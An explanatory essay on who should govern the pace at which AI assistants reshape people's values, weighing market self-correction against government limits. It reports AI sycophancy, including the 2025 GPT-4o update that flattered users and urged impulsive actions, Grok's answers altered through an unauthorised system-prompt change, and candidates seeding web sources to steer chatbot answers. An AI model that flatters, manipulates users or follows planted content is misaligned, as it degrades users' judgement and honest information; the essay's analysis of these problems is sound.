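# Who should control how fast AI assistants change the way people form values

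## How AI assistants come to shape values, and what pace means

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that people consult for information, advice and help with writing. A few companies build the most popular ones and decide how they behave. Many questions concern work, study or the household, but people also ask what they owe an ageing parent or which party deserves their vote, and over time the answers may change what they care about. Philosophers and historians have long studied how inventions alter a society's morals. With AI assistants, a small number of adjustable settings affect a very large number of conversations, which raises the further question of whether a society can decide how quickly its values change, and who should decide.

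### Where influence enters a conversation

A woman might discover that her brother, a builder, has left cash payments off his tax returns for years, and ask an AI assistant whether she should report him.

Any answer includes some considerations and omits others. It might mention the taxpayers who cover the shortfall, her brother's children, her legal position if she ever helped with his books, or the chance that he would pay if she spoke to him first. An answer that focuses on the children leaves her weighing a different question from one that focuses on the taxpayers. Wording also matters, since "tax fraud" and "undeclared income" can describe the same envelope of cash. The answer may give a verdict or only lay out the options. She may then ask for a draft of a message to her brother or a letter to the tax office, which will have a tone she might not have chosen herself.

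How much the draft matters depends on what people do with it. In a pilot programme, Anthropic (2026) let outside research groups study aggregate data on how people use Claude. One group, a Stanford University laboratory, found that in over half of conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted the output rather than using it verbatim. This is some reassurance about drafts, but less about which considerations the assistant selects, since a person can rewrite every sentence of a letter without noticing what it leaves out.

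Values can also enter conversations that aren't about morality. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic examined hundreds of thousands of Claude conversations and catalogued 3,307 distinct values that Claude stated or demonstrated in its answers. Many of these values were practical or concerned knowledge and accuracy.

### Values, persuasion and legitimate change

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is good, right or important. Values differ from beliefs about facts, such as the woman's belief that the brother owes £40,000, and from opinions on policies, such as her view that the government should offer tax evaders an amnesty. She might revise both in an afternoon and still hold the value that loyalty to family outranks duties to strangers. Value formation is the process by which people come to hold, question and revise such standards, through upbringing, experience,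 argument and reflection. Researchers find opinions much easier to measure than values, but a shift in one is weak evidence of a shift in the other.

Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by bypassing or deceiving the person's judgement. Manipulation therefore damages epistemic autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself what to believe and how to inquire. Some of what assistants do does not fit either definition well. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant, can occur without a false statement, and it often makes people more confident of the view they already held. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives. The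 classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back on the first answer, compared with 9% when they did not.

Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She proposes judging a change by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are better than the old. She has good reason to, because a change in someone's values also changes the standard by which they would judge it. Their earlier and later selves may disagree about whether the change was good, and neither is obviously right.

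Her examples involve three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks, goes to concerts, and slowly learns to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques on its members. Ammann counts Daniel's change as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate, based on how far each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, halted or redirected it. Finley, who came to love jazz through videos that a recommendation algorithm kept supplying, falls somewhere in between.

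Someone who consults an assistant seems to fall between Daniel and Finley. She starts the conversation and can end it at any time, but she cannot see which considerations the answer left out, and she has little way of knowing that the company changed the assistant last week.

Ammann also counts it as a harm when a system obstructs a change that a person would have made freely. Suppose an assistant recommends hobbies to a man based on what he already likes. The better it does this, the less likely he is to stumble on something he did not know he could care about. She draws on the idea that values narrow once people write them down as targets, just as school grades can crowd out curiosity. If this goes far enough across a population, it becomes value lock-in, where people's values stop adapting because the systems they rely on keep pulling them back to earlier ones.

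One objection is that a person's deepest values should never change, and that apparent changes of value are only changes in the means of serving them. This objection would be serious if people had a fixed and known list of ultimate values, but most people cannot say which of their values are means and which are ends. Another objection is that a purely procedural test would forbid some welcome changes, such as making everyone on earth peaceful at the press of a button. Ammann accepts this because she thinks giving up the test would risk far worse. The test also applies to speed, since people can redirect a change only if they have time to notice it.

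### Six ways in which technology changes morality

Conversation is only one way a technology can affect morals. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who write on the ethics of technology, distinguish six mechanisms. They discuss social morality, meaning what people believe to be good and right, and leave open whether moral truth ever changes.

Two of the mechanisms concern decisions. A technology can add options, as mechanical ventilators did by making it possible to keep a body going after the brain had failed. This raised new questions about organ donation and led to a new definition of death. AI assistants add the option of getting advice on a family secret without telling another person. A technology can also change the burdens and risks of a decision, as contraception did for sex outside marriage. The woman with the dishonest brother can now produce a competent letter to the tax office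 in two minutes, so the tedious work of writing one no longer gives her a night to think it over.

Three more involve relationships. Technology creates new relationships, most plainly with AI companions, which some people treat as friends. It also changes what people expect within existing ones. Email led people to expect prompt replies, and assistants may lead them to expect a friend to have "asked the AI" before asking for an hour of their time. Finally, technology shifts power within relationships. Car buyers gained power relative to salesmen once they could compare prices online, and a tenant who can have an assistant check a lease gains power relative to the landlord, although both tenant and landlord then depend on the company behind the assistant.

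The last mechanism works through perception. Ultrasound images changed how prospective parents saw a foetus. An assistant that describes ordinary quarrels in therapy terms may similarly change how people see their relatives. Anthropic's study of personal guidance gives the example of a model agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only the user's side.

Danaher and Sætra do not rank the six mechanisms, and they stress that one moral change can lead to others. Contraception weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage, and some researchers think this in turn reduced the stigma of having a child outside it, which nobody had planned. Experiments that test whether a conversation with an AI changes someone's mind capture part of the last mechanism and very little of the other five, so finding a small effect would not prove that AI has little effect on morals.

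### How an assistant gets its manner of answering

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and the model absorbs the attitudes in that writing along with the facts. They then shape how the model answers, a stage called post-training. OpenAI fine-tunes the text-predicting model on a broad set of ideal responses, according to a company description relayed by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Developers generally follow this with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic process scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Whoever decides which responses are ideal, or which earn a high score, has a large influence on the assistant's manner.

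Some companies also write down the character they intend a model to have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) contrasts guiding a model by clear rules and decision procedures with guiding it by cultivated judgement. Such documents make the developer's choices visible, but particular people write them. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 questions from the World Values Survey to a Claude model to investigate whether it reflects the culture of the people who wrote its constitution.

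After training, system prompts and personal memory also shape an assistant's answers. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model in its own product, places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Personal memory is a set of notes stored from a user's earlier conversations and used to tailor later answers to that user. The default is how the assistant behaves when the user has changed no settings.

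All users of a model share the same trained system, so one update changes all their conversations at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

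Ordinary updates do something similar on a smaller scale. In Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers labelled the values in 309,815 conversations and placed each conversation on four scales, one of which runs from deference to caution. The average for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, while the average for its successor, Opus 4.7, was 0.24 towards caution. The difference, a third of a standard deviation, is small compared with the variation between conversations, as the researchers acknowledge, and they measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers. Yet no teacher or newspaper could change tone by that much in so many private conversations on a single day. The averages also differed by language, with more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian, and Anthropic does not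 yet know why.

### What pace consists of

Pace here means how much the values of a population, or its ways of forming them, change in a given time because of AI assistants. For the first half of that definition, a rough estimate is a product of five factors:

pace = *s* × *f* × *d* × *r* × *a*

Here *s* is the share of the population that uses assistants, and *f* is the number of conversations about values that each user has in a year. *d* is the average shift per conversation, which researchers commonly express as a percentage-point effect, meaning the average movement on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement compared with a control group that had no such conversation. *r* is the fraction of the shift that lasts. *a* measures how consistently the shifts point the same way, and equals the share in one direction minus the share in the other, assuming that all are of similar size.

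The following invented numbers only illustrate how the factors combine. Half the population uses assistants (*s* = 0.5), and each user discusses values once a month (*f* = 12). Each conversation moves the user half a point (*d* = 0.5) on a scale of views on whether family loyalty should yield to the law. A tenth of that shift lasts (*r* = 0.1). Sixty per cent of shifts are towards the law and forty per cent towards family loyalty (*a* = 0.2). The population then moves 0.06 points a year towards the law, which no survey would detect. If half of each shift lasted and all shifts were in the same direction, the population would move 1.5 points a year, or 15 in a decade, even though each conversation still moved the user by only half a point.

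The formula is crude. It gives the twelfth conversation the same effect as the first, though people probably become harder to influence, and it ignores what users pass on to people who never use an assistant. An average can also hide changes in individuals. If their shifts cancel exactly, the average stays the same even as their values diverge. The formula also doesn't cover the second half of the definition. For example, people might keep their values but stop discussing them with their friends.

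### Use in late 2026

The share of people who use assistants is the best documented of the five factors. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and OpenAI. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

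Young people matter especially because many of them are forming their values for the first time. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported for 404 Media on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of the young Brazilians used AI daily, as did about 35% in Japan and Italy and 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In those last three countries, nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. AI use is less common among American adults of all ages. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI as a secret confidant*, cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 49% use chatbots and 10% turn to them for emotional support or advice, rising to 20% among those under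 30.

How often people discuss values is harder to establish. Anthropic's researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance. They sorted these requests into nine domains, including ethics. The fourth largest, personal finance, accounted for 11% of the requests, and ethics was smaller, so openly ethical dilemmas must make up less than 0.7% of all conversations. That figure understates how often people discuss values, because the researchers excluded questions put in general terms ("is euthanasia wrong?") and because many conversations about relationships or parenting are also about values. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users had one conversation a week, even half of one per cent would be six million conversations, though those users may well ask for different things than Claude's do.

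The remaining factors are even less certain. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would otherwise have asked. Experiments have measured how much a conversation shifts people's views, but mostly their political opinions. The direction of the shift may also vary between assistants. When a team at Anthropic gave twelve leading models from several companies scenarios that forced a choice between two values, the models behaved differently in a large number of cases. These differences should make some of the shifts cancel out, but only to the extent that people use different assistants.

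### Who could steer, and when

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known, but by the time they are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. AI assistants fit the first half of the dilemma well, since little is known about three or four of the five factors. They fit the second half less well, because an assistant can be changed quickly, as when OpenAI began undoing a bad update within three days. The habit of asking an assistant is more likely to become hard to change, and so are the values themselves, because people whose standards have already shifted will judge the shift by their new standards.

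Four candidates could control the pace, and each influences different factors. Companies choose the training data, the scoring, the written rules, the defaults and the date of each release, so they have the most direct influence on how much a conversation changes people's values and in which direction. Customers influence companies mainly by leaving or threatening to leave, and business customers can also write their own system prompts.

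Governments have less precise tools. They can restrict who uses an assistant, for example by age, which lowers the share of people who use one. They can also prohibit particular practices, demand disclosure or require testing before release. They would find it much harder to decide by statute how an assistant should reply to the woman with the dishonest brother.

A user controls how often she asks an assistant, which one she uses, what it remembers about her, and whether she also talks to a friend. But most of what a population experiences is assistants' default behaviour, and she has no influence over how that affects her neighbours.

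Citizens could work out together, for instance in an assembly chosen by lot, what that default should be on contested questions and how much notice people should get before it changes. Their conclusions would take effect only if a company adopted them or a legislature imposed them.

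## The case for leaving the pace to companies and their customers

Companies already have the most direct influence over assistants, so the simplest policy is to let them set the pace and rely on customers to refuse what they dislike. Defenders of this policy think that it corrects mistakes better than the alternatives do, even if companies are not wise, and that nobody knows enough to decide how fast other people's values should change.

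### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, is a leading advocate of permissionless innovation, the idea that inventors should not need official approval to create something. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach to policy. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares the two to a green light and a red light. Real policies can fall anywhere between them, so the dispute is mostly about which default the law should start from and who must prove that it should change.

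In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer warns that if precaution wins, the result will be fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and less economic growth. Such losses are easy to overlook, because people harmed by an assistant that a regulator approved will complain, while those who would have benefited from a blocked one never find out. For example, a man might keep a prejudice that he would have dropped after a patient conversation with the blocked assistant.

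R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, treat this as one option among several. They describe it as the government only enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards.

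For values, the argument starts from the fact that people choose to use assistants. A dissatisfied user can open a rival assistant in a minute or two, often for free, and ask both the same question. Few earlier influences on people's values were so easy to leave. For example, a child cannot choose different parents, and a villager in 1900 could not easily find another priest.

Competition also limits how far a mistake spreads, because assistants that lean in different directions partly offset one another. If a government required every assistant to answer in the same way, any error in that requirement would push everyone in the same direction.

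No planner knows how fast moral opinion ought to move. If a government had appointed a board in 1960 to stop attitudes to homosexuality from changing too quickly, its members would have judged by the standards of 1960, and many people alive today would regard the delay as a wrong done to them. Prediction is hard even for things that are easy to count. Winter and Bullock point out that forecasters spent more than a decade expecting growth in solar power to level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, similarly argues against hurrying, because the instinct to legislate is often stronger than the justification for it.

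Free-speech advocates object on principle that a legal limit on how fast assistants may change people's values would let officials decide which ideas citizens may encounter and when. A conversation with an assistant consists of words, and American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, an official ban on expression before anyone has heard it. Some advocates also want companies to go further than the law requires. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign, accepted that the First Amendment binds only the government, but still criticised Anthropic for not adopting an American free-speech ethic for Claude. Defenders of leaving the pace to companies and customers think critics should put pressure on a company in public, roughly as this campaign did, and customers should decide whether they care.

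The threshold for acting is the weak point in Thierer's argument, at least for values. Fraud is a concrete, near-term threat, but a drift of a point or two a year in what people think they owe their parents would never look like one. Defenders can reply that a regulator would have the same trouble seeing it, and that freezing assistants would not freeze values, since films, migration and family arguments would keep changing them. This seems to me a good answer to a regulator who wants to set the pace, but a much weaker one to a regulator who only wants companies to measure and publish the effect.

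### What companies tell their assistants to do

Companies currently write their own rulebooks. OpenAI issued the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January, and Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September.

OpenAI has considerably changed its Model Spec's wording on steering users. The first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the heading was "Seek the truth together", and the model was to avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the newest version in which OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully.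 The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

Anthropic approaches the same problem through honesty. Claude may influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

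Both companies therefore rule out manipulation, but their rules leave assistants a good deal of room to choose what to mention. One assistant might remind the woman with the dishonest brother about other taxpayers, another might remind her about his children, and both could be following the rules.

The companies are closer on political balance. OpenAI's February 2025 text made objectivity the default and, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, banned targeted political manipulation. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Anthropic asks Claude to use neutral terms, to represent several perspectives where people lack a consensus, and generally to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. The companies' choices already reflect government pressure as well as customer demand, even without a statute. Fortune (2025) reported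 that Anthropic publicised its work on "political even-handedness" while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

Anthropic has the more developed rule on epistemic autonomy. It wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, be wary of promoting its own views, and consider that one model talks to so many people that small nudges could make opinion more uniform. OpenAI uses the broader term "human agency", which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A rule that OpenAI added in October 2025 also discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

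Microsoft has focused on people's control over the model itself. Its draft code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The ban on hidden reasoning is indirectly relevant to steering, because visible reasoning could help someone work out why a model emphasised one consideration over another. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The code covers only the models Microsoft builds itself, and the company intends it to guide their development from 2027, so it is more a plan for later assistants than a description of present ones.

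### Who can rewrite the rules, and who checks them

Each company can rewrite its own text. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within whatever the developers allow. Users can override some defaults, but they cannot amend the Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before the large revision of October 2026. The September 2025 revision drew partly on public input. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it regarded as style guidance, though Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style.

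Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the company does not specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them, but he also thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend. Microsoft opened a public consultation on its draft and will decide which comments to adopt.

Companies can also change an assistant's manner without changing its rulebook. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the model's tone more measured and grounded. On 3 March it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer caveats and less declarative phrasing, and on 16 March it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe". All four changes came in less than eight weeks. OpenAI said that the first March update directly reflected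 user feedback, as defenders of the market would hope. Users who disliked a change could choose another style in the settings, but OpenAI still decided when most people's experience changed.

A published rule helps customers only if the assistant follows it. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the October text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's own tests of compliance. Anthropic promises to disclose departures from its constitution, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

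Outside researchers have also checked whether AI models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. The companies have since replaced the models and the rules, so the scores mainly show that an outside audit is feasible.

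An audit has no force unless a bad result has consequences for the company. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's discretion to that of a trusted professional, and Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that professionals earn this trust by being accountable. A doctor can lose a licence, but Claude has none, and no outside body bears the consequences of its bad decisions. Defenders would answer that the company can lose customers, which holds it accountable for failures that customers can see.

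### Owners who change the answers

Customers may notice a failure only because it is clumsy. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's xAI offers on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised tighter controls and began publishing the prompts.

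Two months later Musk intervened openly. Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation had been misinformation, which Musk called idiotic and promised to fix in the morning. In the next day's version, the answer was low fertility rates. The New York Times put political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, and to the left on some others.

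The market's defenders reasonably reply that users noticed the South African claims within hours, journalists documented the July changes, and anyone who objected could switch to another assistant. Newspapers also have owners with political views, and free societies put up with them because readers can buy a different paper.

The comparison with newspapers is limited because everyone who buys a paper sees the same front page, while each user of an assistant sees only their own conversations. If the May change had only made Grok mention crime a little more often when people asked about immigration, it might have lasted for months. Publishing the system prompt helps, but an owner can also alter answers through training, and journalists would not find that change in the prompt.

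Switching also protects a population only if enough people do it. A change to ChatGPT's defaults would affect far more people than the same change to a small rival. Leaving an assistant becomes harder as it stores more personal details that a competitor would have to learn again. Customers still have some power. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good the following February.

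OpenAI had also needed to correct GPT-4o's flattery that spring, which makes the model an awkward example of customers holding a company accountable. People may reward an assistant for the wrong things, and there is evidence that they give higher ratings to conversations that weaken their judgement. Companies that sell advertising inside their assistants also have to please advertisers.

### Candidates who edit the answers

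Companies have less control over their assistants than the rulebooks suggest. Assistants now search the web for current events, so people can change the answers by changing what is on the web. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a July New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, describes how American candidates have begun to do this.

Dustin Lloyd was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had little information about him, and one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd used CampSight, a tool from a progressive group that recruits young candidates, to find the gaps in his online presence. It advised him to improve his website and his entries on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, and to post threads on Reddit. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself,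 the chatbot favoured him.

One before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because an assistant can give different answers to the same question on the same day. The research company Caucus AI tested the mechanism more directly and found that new material on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answers in about 12 minutes. It also estimated that at least 16 million voters were getting election information from AI, although it sells advice to campaigns on the subject.

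Defenders of the market can point out that candidates have always courted newspapers and polished their leaflets. Lakins could edit her website too, and voters might be better informed if both candidates explained themselves clearly. Companies also lose customers if their assistants become unreliable, which gives them a reason to choose better sources. A government regulator would struggle just as much to vet an edit that takes effect in 12 minutes.

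I find this persuasive for a contest between two candidates with similar websites, but less so where one side has more money or fewer scruples. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual integrity had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual outlets had. Customers may not notice the result, since voters who know enough to catch a chatbot's errors have little need to ask it. In an experiment before Scotland's election in May 2026, the think tank Demos found that more than a third of chatbots' answers about the vote were inaccurate, including invented candidates and scandals.

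The examples so far concern facts about candidates, so they don't show whether organised groups could use the same method to change how assistants discuss loyalty or duty. That would probably be harder, because no single web page settles what a woman owes her brother.

### When individual choices trap a group

The market case rests on adoption being voluntary. If more than a billion people choose to use something, it presumably makes them better off. An experiment on social media shows how this inference can fail.

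*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), published in the American Economic Review in December 2025, reports a 2023 survey of more than 1,000 students at American colleges. According to the November 2024 draft, the researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs, with real money at stake. In the standard version of the method they used, a computer draws a random price, and participants get the deal if that price is at least the amount they asked for. Asking for too much risks losing a deal they would have liked, so their best strategy is to give an honest figure.

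The researchers then told students that they would carry out a large-scale deactivation at a university if they could recruit two-thirds of its students. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave if the others were also offered money to leave. Finally, they asked how each student valued having all participants deactivate, themselves included.

| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
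|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leaving when others also get a paid offer | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to quit the app on their own but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something for everyone to quit.

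The explanation is that a platform can hurt people who do not use it. Bursztyn and colleagues write the relationship as

individual surplus = market surplus − *u*(0, *X*)

where individual surplus is what a person gains by using the product, given that others use it, and market surplus is what they gain from its existing at all. The last term, *u*(0, *X*), is how well off a non-user is when a fraction *X* of other people use the product, with zero standing for a world in which nobody does. For TikTok, the averages give 55 = −24 − *u*(0, *X*), so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. In other words, being left out costs the average user about $79 over four weeks, and using TikTok recovers $55 of it. When the researchers asked why people stayed on the platforms, fear of missing out was the most common answer.

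The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and maps apps to check whether the students simply disliked big technology companies or the sight of other people on their phones. Students valued these apps less when everyone would lose them together, but still placed a large positive value on them, so a general dislike of phones cannot explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey chose to join the deactivation study, and people willing to consider leaving may like the platforms less than others. Students also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, and for Instagram they put the chance at about 45%. Because those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, the result probably overestimates that value.

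A defender of the market can accept all this and still oppose regulation. People sometimes escape traps by agreement, as when the parents in a school class all decide to delay buying their children phones. Also, the experiment measured what four weeks of a platform were worth to students, and a product can be bad for its users without changing their values.

No published experiment seems to have put the same pair of questions to users of AI assistants, and the answer might depend on the use. A tenant who has an assistant check her lease does not make her neighbour worse off for reading his own, so this use resembles the maps apps. A student whose classmates all polish their essays with AI may feel that she has to do the same, even if she would prefer that none of them did. Something similar could happen with advice if friends come to expect each other to ask an assistant first, because someone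 who would rather talk to a friend would then have fewer friends willing to listen. Researchers could test this by asking students in one year group how much they would need to be paid to give up assistants for a month while their classmates kept using them, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole group to give them up together. They would need to ask separately about coursework and personal advice, because there could be a trap in one and not the other.

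## The case for governments setting limits

A law can change everyone's situation at once, which is the starting point of the case for government limits on AI assistants. On average, the TikTok users in the student experiment would have paid to have everyone leave the app together, but no single user could arrange it. Advocates of limits add that the public has an interest in how citizens form their values, and that the companies now setting the conditions for this answer to investors and customers rather than the public.

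### Why the public has a stake

A person's values affect other people through her vote, her verdict as a juror and what she teaches her children. If a woman takes an assistant's advice and reports her dishonest brother, he bears the consequences even though he never used the assistant. Because he is not a customer, he cannot switch to a rival.

Democracies already intervene in how people form values. They make schooling compulsory, debate the curriculum in public, and often restrict advertising aimed at small children. American regulators once required broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial issues under the Fairness Doctrine, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion* in 1969. At their best, such rules shape the conditions in which people form values but let them reach their own conclusions.

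People can support limits without claiming that officials know the right values or the right speed. The imagined board of 1960 might have held back a moral change, but a company could do the same today by adjusting its assistant's default behavior. Voters could at least have removed the politicians who appointed the board.

Another argument for government limits is that competition can discourage companies from acting alone. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and the managers of both think their assistants agree with people too readily. If only one company makes its assistant franker, it loses five million users to the other, but if both do, almost everyone stays. Neither wants to go first, and a private agreement between them might breach competition law. A law requiring both to change would remove the disadvantage of going first.

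Legal rules about AI assistants' defaults would cover most conversations, since most people use a few popular assistants. People who run freely downloadable models on their own computers would escape most of these rules, because regulators couldn't reach them.

### Dials on how much an answer counts

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail what companies control. Most of them work in psychiatry at King's College London, and they began with reports of people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. They place these cases at the extreme of a spectrum that also includes "epistemic drift", a gradual change in what seems true or plausible.

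They treat an assistant's answers as testimony, like claims from another person. How far testimony changes a belief depends on its precision, which is the weight a listener gives it relative to what she already thinks. In the simplest textbook version of this idea, the new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = (*p* × old belief + *q* × testimony) / (*p* + *q*)

*p* is the weight of the existing belief and *q* is the weight of the assistant's word. Suppose the woman rates her agreement that people should report a relative's tax fraud at 40 out of 100, and the assistant argues for a position at 60. If *p* is 9 and *q* is 1, she moves to 42. If *q* rises to 3, she moves to 45, even though the assistant's argument is identical.

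Morrin and colleagues call the features that may raise or lower this weight "interaction dials". Memory lets an assistant return to something a user told it last month, which makes it seem more like a person who knows her. A warm persona can make what it says seem dependable. Personalisation may favour arguments that suit her outlook. Reply speed may also matter, since slower replies would give her time to check other sources.

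An AI assistant's agreeableness emerges from post-training that rewards agreement, a supportive persona and memory that carries earlier affirmations forward, rather than from a single setting. In experiments, people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and preferred to keep using them, which supports the assumption that a franker assistant would lose users.

Most of these effects are still hypotheses, and Morrin and colleagues propose randomised trials to test them. They expect persona and memory to matter more than low-level settings such as how predictable the wording is. If they are right, a company could change how much each conversation influences people without changing the assistant's arguments, and an auditor who checked transcripts for political balance would find nothing wrong. But reducing that influence would also lead people to give less weight to accurate medical advice, not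 only to flattery.

Supporters of government limits object that AI companies are best placed both to see how their assistants affect people and to act on it. A company can watch the effects of a new default across millions of conversations, while outsiders have to work from small samples. Facebook's 2012 experiment is a precedent. The company changed the emotional tone of 689,003 users' news feeds and found that the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI released no data on how the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 had affected users' interactions.

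They also imagine a company making its assistant more consoling and optimistic throughout one country during a recession, with the stated aim of supporting resilience. The change might relieve distress, but it might also weaken the convictions that lead people to protest, perhaps more in some communities than in others. People outside the company could not easily tell whether this was happening.

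A ministry could request the same change, which is a problem for proposals to shift control of these settings from companies to governments. Morrin and colleagues doubt that any single actor can predict the effects of changing a setting. Their doubt applies to officials as much as to engineers, so it is a stronger reason to scrutinize whoever controls the settings than to transfer control.

Their proposals mostly fit this reading. Companies would assess significant changes in advance, publish short descriptions of what they changed and why, and monitor the results. Clinicians and users would report suspected harm to an independent body, as British doctors report the side effects of medicines through the Yellow Card scheme. Some personas would carry health warnings, and independent researchers would get access to study planned changes.

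### Europe's ban on manipulation

Some limits already exist. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the rule by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

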